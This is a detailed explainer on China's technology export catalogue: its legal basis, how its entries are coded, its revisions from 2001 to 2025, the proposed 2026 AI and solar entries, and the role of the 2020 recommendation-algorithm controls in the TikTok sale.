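# China's export catalogue for technologies and its proposed 2026 controls on artificial intelligence

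## What the catalogue is and the law behind it

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) proposed adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which lists know-how that Chinese companies may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern artificial intelligence, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The new entries are a draft, open for comment until 15 November, but since 16 October anyone about to export a technology on the draft list has had to register the transfer with MOFCOM first.

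Both steps come from MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026). The proposed entries (the 2026 draft) prohibit nothing and require no licence until the ministries adopt them. The duty to register (interim registration) has applied since 16 October and runs until the revised catalogue takes effect. In an interview published as CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson said that 14 of the technologies fall in the prohibited part of the catalogue and 26 in the restricted part. The spokesperson called the revision routine upkeep of a list that the ministries have adjusted several times since 2001.

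The catalogue is older than the debate over AI and covers many other technologies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated the version in force since July 2025 as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). The prohibited part has 23 entries, including silkworm breeding, firework formulas, the core engines of aviation gas turbines, the editing of human germ cells and the key acupuncture points for anaesthesia in cranial surgery. Fourteen more would be a large addition. The restricted part is much longer.

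### Three classes of technology

Article 16 of the Foreign Trade Law, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国对外贸易法* (2025), allows goods and technology to cross the border freely unless another law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The catalogue lists exceptions to that rule, classing each technology as prohibited or restricted. *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), from the Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO), explains that any technology not in the catalogue is classed as freely exportable, though another law may still restrict it.

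The Regulations on the Administration of Import and Export of Technologies (*中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例*), issued in 2001 by the State Council, China's cabinet, set out what each class means for an exporter. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and no licence is available. To export a restricted technology, the exporter needs preliminary approval before opening substantive negotiations with the foreign side, and then a licence. The contract has no effect until the day the authorities issue that licence. For a freely exportable technology, the exporter only has to register the contract, which is valid from the moment the parties lawfully conclude it, whether or not they have registered it.

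The penalties differ just as widely. An exporter who fails to register the contract for a free technology receives a warning and an order to correct this, and is fined up to 50,000 yuan only after refusing to comply. Someone who exports a prohibited technology, or a restricted one without a licence, risks prosecution for smuggling, illegal business operations or leaking state secrets. If the conduct is not a crime, the Regulations let MOFCOM confiscate the proceeds and impose a fine of one to five times their amount. The Foreign Trade Law also allows a ban of one to three years from the trade concerned.

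The class a technology belongs to therefore matters a great deal, and the exporter has to make the first judgement. The spokesperson said that, for interim registration, companies must decide for themselves whether the list covers their technology.

### How to read an entry

Each entry has a code, a name and a set of control points. In CSET's translation, the entry on traditional paper is among the simplest.

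| Part | Text of the entry | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 082201J | 08 is the year of listing, 2008; 22 is the paper industry in China's national classification of industries; 01 is the entry's place within that industry; J stands for *jinzhi*, "prohibited" |
| Name | Paper manufacturing technology | The general type of technology |
| Control points | Xuan paper production technology; Qian'an mulberry bark painting and calligraphy paper formulation and production technology | The versions of the technology that the entry covers |

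The code for a restricted entry ends in X, for *xianzhi*, instead of J. For example, 252604X is the code for making positive electrode materials for batteries, which the ministries listed in 2025 (25) under the chemical industry (26), fourth in order (04), and restricted (X).

An exporter can learn very little from an entry's name alone, because the control points can narrow what the entry covers. The control points for "paper manufacturing technology" limit it to the technology for making two traditional papers, one of them the soft Xuan paper that calligraphers use. A company that sells a foreign partner its process for making office paper is outside the entry and only has to register its contract.

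In more technical fields the control points often contain numbers. The entry on carbon insulation covers methods of producing certain rigid, low-density materials that have any one of several properties, including a carbon content above 99.9 per cent or the ability to work at more than 2,000 °C. An engineer can check these by measurement. Other control points are less definite. The restricted entry on genetic engineering names several kinds of newly discovered gene and then adds "Other important newly discovered genes and vectors", with no test of importance. The spokesperson said the 2026 draft was precise because most of its technologies carry specific technical indicators. One of the solar entries, for example, applies to polysilicon plants with a capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes a year on a single line. Because some technologies lack such indicators, an exporter has to check whether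 each AI entry gives a figure or only a description.

### Why the know-how and not the product

The catalogue stops a Chinese mill from teaching a foreign competitor how to make Xuan paper, but it does not stop the mill from selling the paper abroad. The State Council's Regulations define a technology export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Their examples are the assignment of a patent or of the right to apply for one, a patent licence, the transfer of a trade secret and technical services. The sale of finished goods is not among them, and MOFCOM's spokesperson confirmed that the 2026 draft still does not cover products made with a listed technology.

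The reasoning is partly commercial, because a seller who hands over the process for making a product, rather than the product itself, may create a rival. It is also partly about security, because a recipient who has the process no longer depends on Chinese supply and can use it for purposes that China cannot see. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) stressed that China once mainly imported technology but now exports it as well, so it has core technologies that it wants to keep from leaving the country.

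Technology is hard to separate from a product when the product itself contains the know-how. The silkworm entry, for example, covers the insects' genetic resources but exempts first-generation hybrids, presumably because a hybrid's offspring do not reliably keep its traits, so a buyer could not start a breeding line from them. Announcement No. 48 similarly extends the solar entries to the key equipment that embodies the listed technologies. The spokesperson explained that solar know-how usually goes abroad with a production line, as engineers install, adjust and upgrade it. The extension affects only equipment that carries a technology meeting the control points.

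A trained AI model is more like the silkworm than the sheet of paper, because a company can copy its file at almost no cost and the recipient can run and alter the copy without the maker's help. For AI, the spokesperson therefore made the controls depend only on whether a restricted technology moves from China to a place abroad, not on whether foreigners use the model.

### From the Foreign Trade Law to the catalogue

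The catalogue is the lowest of three layers of rules. The top layer is the Foreign Trade Law, a statute of the national legislature. The State Council's Regulations, in force since 1 January 2002, apply that law to technology. The two ministries issue the catalogue by announcement.

Article 18 of the law lists twelve grounds on which the state may prohibit or restrict trade in goods or technology or take "other necessary measures". They include national security, public morals, health, the environment, shortages at home, and the wish to establish a domestic industry. The twelfth covers any other case where a restriction is needed, so the list does little to confine the ministries. Article 19 gives the state wider powers over fissile material and arms, and permits any necessary measure in wartime or another international emergency. The catalogue opens with its own shorter set of principles,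 which cover security and public interest, health and environment, other Chinese laws, and treaties. These are worded the same for prohibited and restricted technologies, so an exporter cannot learn from them why a given technology is in one part and not the other.

Article 20 gives MOFCOM, together with other departments of the State Council, the power to draw up, adjust and publish the catalogues of prohibited and restricted goods and technologies. For technology exports, MOFCOM's partner is MOST. The legislature does not have to vote on changes, and Article 20 itself does not require a public comment period. MOFCOM's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), the notice of the July 2025 revision, put the two ministries' amendments into force on the day it was published. For the 2026 draft, however, the ministries allowed a month for comments and, according to the spokesperson, had already consulted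 research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. The spokesperson also promised that technologies would come off the list when they are no longer advanced.

Article 20 gives MOFCOM a second, faster power to temporarily prohibit or restrict, with the State Council's approval, a particular technology that is not in the catalogue. Interim registration looks milder, since it neither bans a transfer nor makes it wait for a licence. The spokesperson cited Articles 18 and 20 together as the basis for registration, but it probably fits better under "other necessary measures" in Article 18. This has some practical importance, because the law's penalty clause for prohibited and unlicensed exports also applies to those who fail to carry out such measures.

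Older commentary uses different numbers for these articles because the NPC Standing Committee revised the law on 27 December 2025, with effect from 1 March 2026, and much of the text moved. In December 2025, JETRO still cited Article 15 for the grounds that are now in Article 18. The Regulations, which the State Council last amended in November 2020, cite Article 16 for those grounds. That reference is left over from an earlier numbering, and today's Article 16 instead declares trade free. MOFCOM's citations in October 2026 match the revised law.

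Besides renumbering articles, the legislature rewrote the law's opening statement of purpose, as the side-by-side comparison of the old and new versions in *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) shows. The old statement referred to opening up, orderly trade and the rights of traders. The new one adds the protection of national sovereignty, security and development interests.

### The separate regime for dual-use items

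China controls some exports under a different statute, the Export Control Law of 2020, which mainly covers dual-use items, meaning goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. *China's New Export Control Regulations* (Geopolitechs, 2024) traces this regime to the 1990s, when China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and began to write rules against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The 2020 law united the scattered rules and made national security their first aim. In October 2024 the government added detailed regulations for dual-use items. MOFCOM controls gallium, germanium, graphite and certain drones, which often appear in news reports, through announcements under this regime and not through the catalogue.

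CSET counts three main documents that list China's controlled exports: the catalogue and two dual-use lists. Dual-use items also have a licensing catalogue, which MOFCOM and the customs administration revised with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the compliance service ChemRadar. The table below follows JETRO's comparison of the two kinds of licence, with the fine for technology exports taken from the State Council's Regulations.

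| | Catalogue | Dual-use regime |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Foreign Trade Law; technology Regulations | Export Control Law; dual-use Regulations |
| What it lists | Technologies | Goods, technologies and services |
| What counts as an export | A transfer from inside China to outside through trade, investment or cooperation | A transfer across the border, and also supply by a Chinese person or organisation to a foreign one |
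| Who decides on a licence | Provincial commerce and science departments | MOFCOM, after the exporter applies through the provincial commerce department |
| What the reviewers weigh | Trade, industrial and science policy; national security; China's international commitments | National security; international commitments; sensitivity of the item; destination; end user and end use; the exporter's record |
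| Fine for exporting without a licence | One to five times the proceeds | Five to ten times the proceeds, or 500,000 to 3 million yuan if the proceeds are small |

Officials who review a restricted technology for a licence consider, among other things, whether the export helps China's industry and scientific progress, while those who review a dual-use item consider who will receive it and for what use. Interim registration is slightly closer to the dual-use approach, since exporters must state the recipient and the intended use. It is hard to know how reviewers apply the catalogue's criteria. JETRO found that the authorities had published no figures on licence applications and no penalty cases.

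MOFCOM can also aim the dual-use regime at particular buyers. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports of all dual-use items to military users and for military purposes in Japan. 蒋, 熊 and 时 (2026) read this as part of a trend towards controls with a named target in *中国出口管制的常态化演进*, a review from the law firm Han Kun. On 22 June MOFCOM added ten American companies to a control list under the Export Control Law (Arnold & Porter, *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*, 2026). The catalogue names technologies, not customers, and the spokesperson insisted that the 2026 revision was not directed at any particular country or company. But officials have wide discretion in licensing, so this does not guarantee equal treatment. Article 40 of the Foreign Trade Law also allows MOFCOM to cut off foreign persons who harm China's sovereignty, security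 or development interests.

The dual-use regulations can also apply after an item has left China. Article 49 lets MOFCOM require foreign companies to follow Chinese rules when they supply goods that contain specified Chinese items or that they made with specified Chinese technology. Geopolitechs compares this to the American rules that reach foreign-made chips and machines, but notes that the Chinese text lets MOFCOM decide whether to apply the rule. The technology Regulations define export more narrowly, in wording that covers only the transfer out of China.

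Both regimes can cover the same technology, because both protect national security and neither list was drawn up to exclude the other. Several entries in the catalogue have obvious military uses, such as methods of hardening chips against radiation and the encryption of commands to satellites. Article 42 of the Regulations leaves nuclear, military and other export-controlled technologies to their own rules, and the July 2025 notice states that dual-use technologies in the catalogue fall under export control. JETRO concludes that an exporter of such a technology needs only the dual-use licence. That seems right, but the exporter still has to check both sets of lists. Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, a law firm's review, treats technology export rules and export control as separate duties for a Chinese company that invests abroad. The body of Announcement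 No. 48 does not repeat the sentence about dual-use technologies, but Article 42 would apply to the new AI entries anyway.

### Terms from artificial intelligence

The AI entries use specialized terms. "Large model" is the Chinese rules' term for a large AI model of the kind behind chatbots. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them, and developers use their count as a measure of the model's size. Its weights are the values those numbers have after training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open models, says the weights "capture what the model has learned". Anyone who has the weights and some supporting material can run the model without its developer. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists this material as a description of the model's architecture, the code to run it and the tokenizer, which cuts text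 into units the model can process.

Training compute is the total number of calculations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like it because they can measure it and it has some relation to a model's ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that using more computing power in the initial training still improves models, but that a growing part of the gains comes from techniques developers apply afterwards. Two models with the same training compute may therefore differ a good deal in ability.

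In an open release, a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats publishing the weights alone as enough to qualify, and prefers the term "open-weight" to "open source" for most such models because their developers keep the training data and methods private. It also stresses that a developer cannot undo an open release. Announcement No. 48 uses *kaiyuan*, the ordinary Chinese word for open source, in its exemption for technology that is already public, but its main text does not define the word.

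An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, often by operating other software. Unlike earlier systems, agents can act and directly affect their surroundings and the systems they connect to, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. When a Chinese developer serves a foreign customer through an API from its own machines, the answers go abroad but the model's weights stay on those machines.

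## How the catalogue was revised from 2001 to 2025

The ministries have issued five versions of the catalogue, and on the whole it has become shorter. Only the 2020 revision made it longer.

| Issued | Added | Removed | Amended | Prohibited | Restricted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | – | – | – | 33 | 168 | 201 |
| 16 September 2008 | net fall of 51 | | | 33 | 117 | 150 |
| 28 August 2020 | 23 | 9 | 21 | 29 | 135 | 164 |
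| 21 December 2023 | 4 | 34 | 37 | 24 | 110 | 134 |
| 15 July 2025 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 23 | 109 | 132 |

The totals for 2001 and 2008 come from the Library of Congress (2008). Those in the later rows are calculated from the changes the ministries announced, and match the totals published in 2023. If the ministries adopted all 40 technologies in the 2026 draft as separate entries and removed nothing, the catalogue would grow to 172 entries. It would still be shorter than in 2001, but it would have 37 prohibited entries, more than any earlier version.

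### From 2001 to 2020

China drew up the catalogue when it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. The catalogue was originally meant for ordinary technologies with no bearing on security, according to *中国における「輸出禁止・輸出制限技術リスト」の施行について* (2023), by CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export control.

The ministries issued a new version in 2008, and it replaced the first one six weeks later, on 1 November, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 489/2008* (2008). The number of restricted entries fell by almost a third, while the number of prohibited entries stayed at 33. The catalogue still covered fields from farming and coal to drugs and electronics. JETRO's *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の概要* (2021) attributes the overhaul to technical progress since 2001. Jing, Li and colleagues, of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, also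 mention a revision in 2007, but MOFCOM's history of the catalogue does not include it.

The next revision came twelve years later, in 2020. The official list of changes, *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》调整内容* (2020), has 53 items. The ministries removed four prohibited entries, among them the production of synthetic caffeine and of riboflavin (vitamin B2), and five restricted ones, including a poultry vaccine and firewall software. The 23 new entries are all restricted and include drones, 3D printing of metal, large wind tunnels, bearings for rockets and satellites, cryptography, and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The ministries also amended 21 existing entries, and one of these amendments added the AI technologies whose restriction complicated the sale of TikTok.

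According to Ouyang (2020), in *List of technologies banned from export released*, MOFCOM said the 2020 revision aimed to regulate technology exports, promote technical progress, widen cooperation with foreign countries and safeguard economic security. The growth of China's technology exports explains more, because a country that sells more know-how has more reason to watch what it sells. These exports rose from $20 billion in 2013, less than half the value of China's technology imports, to $32.1 billion in 2019, when the two were almost equal, according to Zhong (2020), in *No bias in tech export curbs*. JETRO adds that the United States was then preparing its own controls on emerging technologies, and sees the Chinese revision as partly a response to the same trend.

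MOFCOM also promised in 2020 to shorten the catalogue considerably, as Jing and colleagues noted. It did so in the next round.

### The 2023 revision

On 21 December 2023 the ministries removed 34 entries, 6 of them prohibited and 28 restricted. The removed entries included the manufacture of plant growth regulators, the manufacture of medical diagnostic equipment, and the extraction and recognition of target features (Covington, *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2023). The ministries added one prohibited entry, on human cell cloning and gene editing, and three restricted ones, on crop hybrids, machinery for handling bulk materials, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They described the revision as an adjustment to changing technology, while Wang and Zhu's *China eases curbs on tech exports* (2023) presented it as a loosening.

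The revision loosened controls on much of the list. The restricted entry on supercomputers had applied from 130 billion operations, presumably per second, and the new text raised the threshold to 97 trillion, about 750 times as high. The entry on machine translation had covered translation between Chinese and foreign languages in general. It now covers only translation out of Chinese, and only by systems that score above 4.5 out of 5.

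For drones, by contrast, the ministries kept the 2020 controls and added two control points, one for payloads such as infrared sensors and radar, and one for flight-control software. According to CISTEC, the revision removed many ordinary technologies from the catalogue and added more high technologies that matter for security.

CISTEC put rare-earth magnets in the title of its note. Rare earths are a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong permanent magnets, and China dominates their processing. The entry was not new in 2023, however. Covington lists it among the amendments, and its code, 083201J, dates it to 2008. It now prohibits the export of four kinds of know-how:

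- separating rare earths from one another by liquid extraction
- producing rare-earth metals and alloys
- making samarium-cobalt, neodymium-iron-boron and cerium magnets
- preparing rare-earth calcium oxyborate, a crystal material.

The first three cover the chain from mixed ore concentrate to finished magnet. The restricted part deals with the earlier stages. The public draft of this revision, MOFCOM's *关于《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》修订公开征求意见的通知* (2022), required a licence for methods of mining and dressing rare-earth ore and for the recipes of the extraction chemicals. A Chinese company could therefore apply for a licence to help a foreign mine, but not a foreign magnet factory.

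### The 2025 revision

The revision of 15 July 2025 was much smaller. It added one entry, which restricts exports of technology for preparing battery cathode (positive electrode) materials. The entry covers lithium iron phosphate (common in electric cars), the related lithium manganese iron phosphate, and the phosphate raw materials for both. JETRO notes that the controls apply only to technologies that meet all of several conditions.

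The one amendment changed the restricted entry on non-ferrous metals. The ministries added five control points on lithium, which include making lithium carbonate and lithium hydroxide from the mineral spodumene, extracting lithium from brine, purifying lithium solutions and producing lithium metal. They also rewrote the control point on gallium, a by-product of refining alumina. The old text specified a "dissolution method" for recovering gallium from the refinery's liquor. CSET translates the new text as covering methods "such as ion exchange", so it covers more than one process. The change complements the dual-use controls on gallium itself.

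China removed three entries on building from the catalogue. One prohibited exports of traditional Chinese building techniques, which in the 2022 draft meant the crafts of making and decorating with traditional materials. Another restricted exports of the pigments and methods of traditional decorative painting. The third restricted exports of technology for keeping a room's temperature steady to within 0.01 °C.

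Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025) translates the spokesperson's reasons for the changes. The spokesperson said the ministries removed the building entries so that the world could share in China's achievements in that field, and added the battery entry because the technology was increasingly used in unspecified "sensitive sectors". The spokesperson said the metals amendment merely reflected technical developments.

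### Why technologies join or leave the list

MOFCOM's promise in 2026 to remove technologies that are no longer advanced suggests that the ministries delete an entry once the technology is commonplace, and add one when China leads a field or sees a security use. Many of the revisions fit this pattern. In 2020 the ministries deleted the entry on caffeine synthesis, which there was little reason left to guard. They also dropped firewall software that year and added entries on detecting advanced attacks, tracing attackers and writing malicious code. The 2022 draft still restricted the main magnets of hospital scanners with a field of 0.6 tesla or more, although 1.5 tesla is now ordinary, and the final text deleted the entry. When only the less advanced versions of a technology had spread, as with supercomputers, the ministries kept the entry but raised its threshold.

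The building entries do not fit this pattern. Traditional painted decoration is no less advanced than it was in 2008, and it is no older than Xuan paper or acupuncture, which remain prohibited. MOFCOM said it wanted foreigners to have the technology. One plausible reason is that Chinese contractors and restorers working abroad have to take it with them, though the ministry did not say so.

The additions also served different purposes. Of the 23 entries added in 2020, the newspaper commentary *调整限制出口技术目录,势在必行* (宋, 2020) counted 12 in manufacturing and 5 in computing, both fields in which Chinese companies had become much more competitive. Four of the other six are meant to keep biological resources in the country: two concern cashmere goats, one protected wild plants and one newly discovered crop genes. The prohibition on editing human germ cells, added in 2023, was made for ethical reasons.

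Solar power is the hardest case for the simple method. The 2022 draft would have restricted exports of the technology for making large silicon wafers for solar cells. 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2023) point out in *因时而变*, a review from the law firm Han Kun, that mainland Chinese companies had led the world for years in capacity at all four main stages of solar production. By the simple method, the entry should have been adopted. But those companies were planning factories abroad that would need the know-how. They objected strongly, and the ministries dropped the entry. In 2026 the ministries proposed 12 solar entries. China's lead was not new by then, so the ministries had probably changed their view of the factories abroad.

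A Chinese lead in a technology is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an entry. Because the ministries can also list a technology for its security uses, an entry is weak evidence of a lead, and this applies to the AI entries in the 2026 draft too. CSET reads the battery entry as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in the technology, which is probably right for batteries.

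### How much the drafts changed

The 2023 revision best shows how the catalogue can change between a public draft and the final text. The December 2022 draft proposed seven new entries. The table follows 段 and colleagues' comparison of the draft and the final text.

| Proposed in December 2022 | Result in December 2023 |
|---|---|
| All vehicle-mounted lidar | Only lidar that passes one of six thresholds, such as a range over 2 km |
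| Cloning of human somatic (body) cells and all human gene editing | Only editing of germ cells that is ethically controversial and could do great harm |
| Solar wafers | Dropped |
| CRISPR gene editing | Dropped |
| Synthetic biology | Dropped |
| Hybrid breeding of endangered, rare and important species | Adopted |
| Machinery for handling bulk materials | Adopted |

How much an entry covers depends heavily on its control points, as the change to lidar shows. The draft entry would have covered every Chinese maker of sensors for self-driving cars. The final thresholds, a range of 2 kilometres and an accuracy of 2 millimetres, are far beyond such products. 段 and colleagues cite the AT128, a widely used sensor from the Chinese company Hesai, which has a range of about 210 metres and measures distance to within 3 centimetres. People in the industry concluded that the entry covered no car lidar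 then on the market. The draft also restricted deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of data traffic, at speeds from 10 gigabits per second. The final text raised that threshold to 500 gigabits per second, which left much of the trade in network equipment unrestricted.

On gene editing, companies argued that Chinese research still depended on foreign partners and suggested limiting the ban to germ cells, which the ministries did. In each of these cases, the final text was narrower than the draft.

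The 2025 round gives less reason to expect concessions. According to Geopolitechs, the draft of 2 January covered the same matters that appeared in July, namely cathode materials, lithium and gallium extraction, and traditional building. The entry codes offer indirect evidence about the 2020 round. Codes then began with the year in which officials compiled the entry, as the 2008 catalogue explains, and the codes of all 23 entries added in 2020 begin with 18. The ministries had therefore probably written these entries, at least in outline, for the 2018 draft. This evidence doesn't cover new control points within older entries, which is how the 2020 round added AI technologies.

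Companies that objected in 2023 could cite specific products and overseas plans, and propose a number or a narrower definition. Exporters of AI or solar technology who did the same by 15 November 2026 have some precedent. But the ministries say they consulted leading companies before publishing the 2026 draft, so they may already have heard the main objections.

### From draft to final text

The last three rounds took between six and a half months and just over two years.

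| Draft published | Final text | Time between | New entries adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2018 | 28 August 2020 | 25 months | 23 |
| 30 December 2022 | 21 December 2023 | just under 12 months | 4 |
| 2 January 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 6½ months | 1 |

The first date comes from USITO's *MOFCOM released the revised drafts of the Catalogues of Technologies*, a notice for American technology companies, and Zhong confirms the year. Comments on that draft closed on 22 August 2018, and the ministries adopted it two years later, during the TikTok negotiations. Comments on the next draft closed on 28 January 2023, almost eleven months before the final text.

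Counted from 16 October 2026, the shortest of these intervals would end in late April 2027, the middle one in early October 2027 and the longest in November 2028. Three cases are too few to show which is the best guide. The rounds have become faster, but they have also had fewer additions, and the 40 now proposed would be the most since the ministries began to publish drafts of this kind. Interim registration could mean earlier or later adoption, because it suggests that the ministries consider the matter urgent but also lets them monitor the trade while they take their time. Adoption during 2027 seems most likely, although the Foreign Trade Law sets no minimum interval and would allow an earlier date.

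Revisions to the catalogue may take effect without warning. The 2008 version took effect six weeks after publication, but the 2020, 2023 and 2025 revisions all took effect on the day the ministries published them. Under the 2023 text, Announcement No. 57, a company still negotiating the export of a newly restricted technology on 21 December needed preliminary approval from that day.

Interim registration appears to have no precedent in the catalogue's history. The notice of December 2022 asked the public for comments by e-mail, fax or post, and placed no duty on exporters while the draft was open. USITO and Geopolitechs also mention only a call for comments in their accounts of the 2018 and January 2025 drafts. A solar company that exported its wafer technology in early 2023 could treat it as freely exportable and, under the ordinary rules that Jing and colleagues describe, had 60 days after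 the contract took effect to register it. Interim registration, by contrast, has to come before the transfer.

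## The 2020 entries on recommendation algorithms and the sale of TikTok

In August 2020 the two ministries restricted exports of several AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation algorithm that chooses videos for TikTok's users. Those restrictions are still in force. At the time, TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, was negotiating the sale of the app's American business under an order from the US president. TikTok is the best-known case of the catalogue affecting a sale.

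### The text of August 2020

In 2020, China added the AI technologies as five new control points, numbered 17 to 21, to an existing restricted entry called "information processing technology". Gulf News and Caixin's *Who Will Be Affected by China's New Tech Export Restrictions?* (2020) counted them among the 23 new entries, but the official list of changes records them as an amendment to an existing one. Most of that entry covers computer processing of Chinese text, such as recognizing handwritten characters.

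The table condenses the translation in CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology Exports* (2020).

| No. | Technology | Examples in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Speech synthesis | Designing, recording and labelling a collection of speech; analysing speech signals; predicting features from text; building statistical models |
| 18 | AI interactive interfaces | Speech recognition; microphone arrays; waking a device by voice; understanding what the user wants |
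| 19 | Speech evaluation | Scoring reading aloud and free speech automatically; detecting errors of pronunciation |
| 20 | Intelligent marking of exams | Recognising printed and handwritten text in scans and photographs; correcting Chinese and English compositions |
| 21 | Personalised information push based on data analysis | None |

An "interactive interface" here is what a person uses to talk to a device. "Push" means a service selects information and sends it to users who have not asked for it. CSET translated the term as "recommendation", which is what push is in an app such as TikTok.

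The examples for the first four technologies all end in "etc.", so they illustrate the control point without setting its limits. The control point on personalised push had no examples, so until December 2023 exporters could judge its scope only from its name.

### What a recommendation algorithm does

TikTok holds far more videos than anyone could watch, and most users do not search for a particular one, so a recommendation algorithm decides what each user sees next. It typically narrows the videos to a manageable number of candidates, estimates how likely the user is to finish, like or share each one, and puts the highest-scoring videos first. It then records what the user does and uses this to adjust its next estimates. Someone who watches three cooking videos to the end and skips a football clip will soon see more cooking videos.

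When the ministries rewrote the control point in December 2023, they listed the parts of such a system. In CSET's translation of the 2023 catalogue they are technologies for:

- learning a user's preferences
- perceiving those preferences in real time
- modelling the features of the content
- matching preferences with content
- running the computations across many machines at once, fast enough to keep up with users.

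The sale of a recommendation system can include the code, which contains the method, and the trained model, which contains the patterns learned from users' behaviour. A buyer who receives the code without the trained model can train a new one on its own users' data, if it has enough. This distinction became important in the settlement over TikTok's American business.

### A type of technology with no level of performance

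None of the five control points included a numerical threshold. The ministries did set thresholds for other technologies in the same revision, such as imaging spectrometers with more than 500 channels and methods of producing a vacuum below a stated pressure. For personalised push, the exporter only had to determine whether the technology analysed data and used the results to choose information for individuals.

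Software that an online bookshop uses to suggest titles based on past purchases fits that description as well as TikTok's does. The control would apply even if the bookshop showed that its software was ten years old or that the foreign buyer already had something better.

Caixin pointed out in 2020 that the revision could affect drones and mobile phones as well as TikTok, since smartphones, robots and wearable devices commonly use voice recognition. A phone maker could still sell handsets with voice recognition, but it needed a licence to give a foreign partner the underlying technology.

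Experts quoted in *China's updated rule on tech exports 'to better protect firms'* (He, 2020) called the rule "a precise lever" for raising concerns about technology transfers and described it as essentially defensive. The rule's wording is imprecise, so "precise" fits only the way officials can use it. They can approve routine applications and hold up the one that worries them.

### The attempted sale in 2020

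President Trump issued two orders against TikTok in August 2020, arguing that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data through the app. The order of 6 August prohibited American transactions with ByteDance after 45 days. The order of 14 August required ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business within 90 days, by 12 November. The American companies Microsoft and Oracle were among those who wanted to buy it, and Gulf News reported that the assets for sale also included TikTok's operations in Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

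The ministries published the revised catalogue on Friday 28 August, with immediate effect. The next day Xinhua, the state news agency, published an interview with Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing. Cui said that the control points on interactive interfaces and personalised push might cover ByteDance's technology, and that the company should apply for a licence if it planned to export any of it. He argued that TikTok's foreign business depended on a continuing supply of algorithms from China, so any new owner would probably need code or technical services from there.

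Under that argument, if TikTok needed regular updates from ByteDance's engineers in China, each delivery could count as a new export. A buyer might otherwise have said that, because TikTok already operated in the United States, the technology had left China long before the ministries restricted it.

CSET took Xinhua's publication of the interview as a sign that the leadership was moving towards blocking the sale. It also thought that choosing Cui, an academic and not an official, meant the government could still let the deal go ahead without contradicting itself. On Sunday 30 August ByteDance said it would strictly comply with the revised catalogue and the rules on technology exports.

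The law firm Pillsbury was more cautious, advising in *China Tightens Technology Export Control Rules* that ByteDance might need approval if the sale involved exporting technology that the catalogue covered, such as algorithms. A sale of the brand, the users and the American offices without the algorithm might therefore need no licence, but it would be worth much less to the buyer.

ByteDance could still meet the American deadline of 12 November under the new rule. The ministries had published the rule 76 days earlier, and CEP Magazine (2020) put the Chinese review at 30 days or more. Feng, Qu and Lee also judged the two timetables compatible in *China's new tech export restrictions further cloud US TikTok sale*. The greater difficulty was that exporters need preliminary approval before substantive negotiations, and ByteDance had already been negotiating for weeks while its technology was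 still freely exportable.

On 13 September ByteDance told Microsoft that it would not accept it as the buyer. A week later it announced a plan for Oracle and the retailer Walmart to take up to 20 per cent of a new company, TikTok Global, instead. ByteDance said that the plan involved no transfer of algorithms or technology, though Oracle would be able to inspect the source code for security. But on 24 September it confirmed that it had applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau for an export licence.

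The authorities announced no decision on that application. One soon became unnecessary because American courts blocked the restrictions on the app, Trump lost the November election, and in June 2021 President Biden withdrew the order of 6 August.

### From renewed pressure to the joint venture

The issue arose again in 2023, when the Biden administration pressed ByteDance to sell TikTok. On 23 March, hours before TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, testified to Congress, MOFCOM's spokesperson said that China would firmly oppose a forced sale, and that a sale or divestiture would involve technology exports and need approval under Chinese law. The ministry was now openly making the connection between TikTok and the catalogue that a professor had made in 2020.

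In December 2023 the ministries rewrote the AI control points. They limited those on speech synthesis, interactive interfaces and exam marking to technology specialised for Chinese and the languages of China's ethnic minorities, and dropped the separate one on speech evaluation. They kept the control point on personalised push, with the new list of components and no limit on language. The catalogue therefore still covered the algorithm that selected videos for American users, though probably not an English-language voice interface for them.

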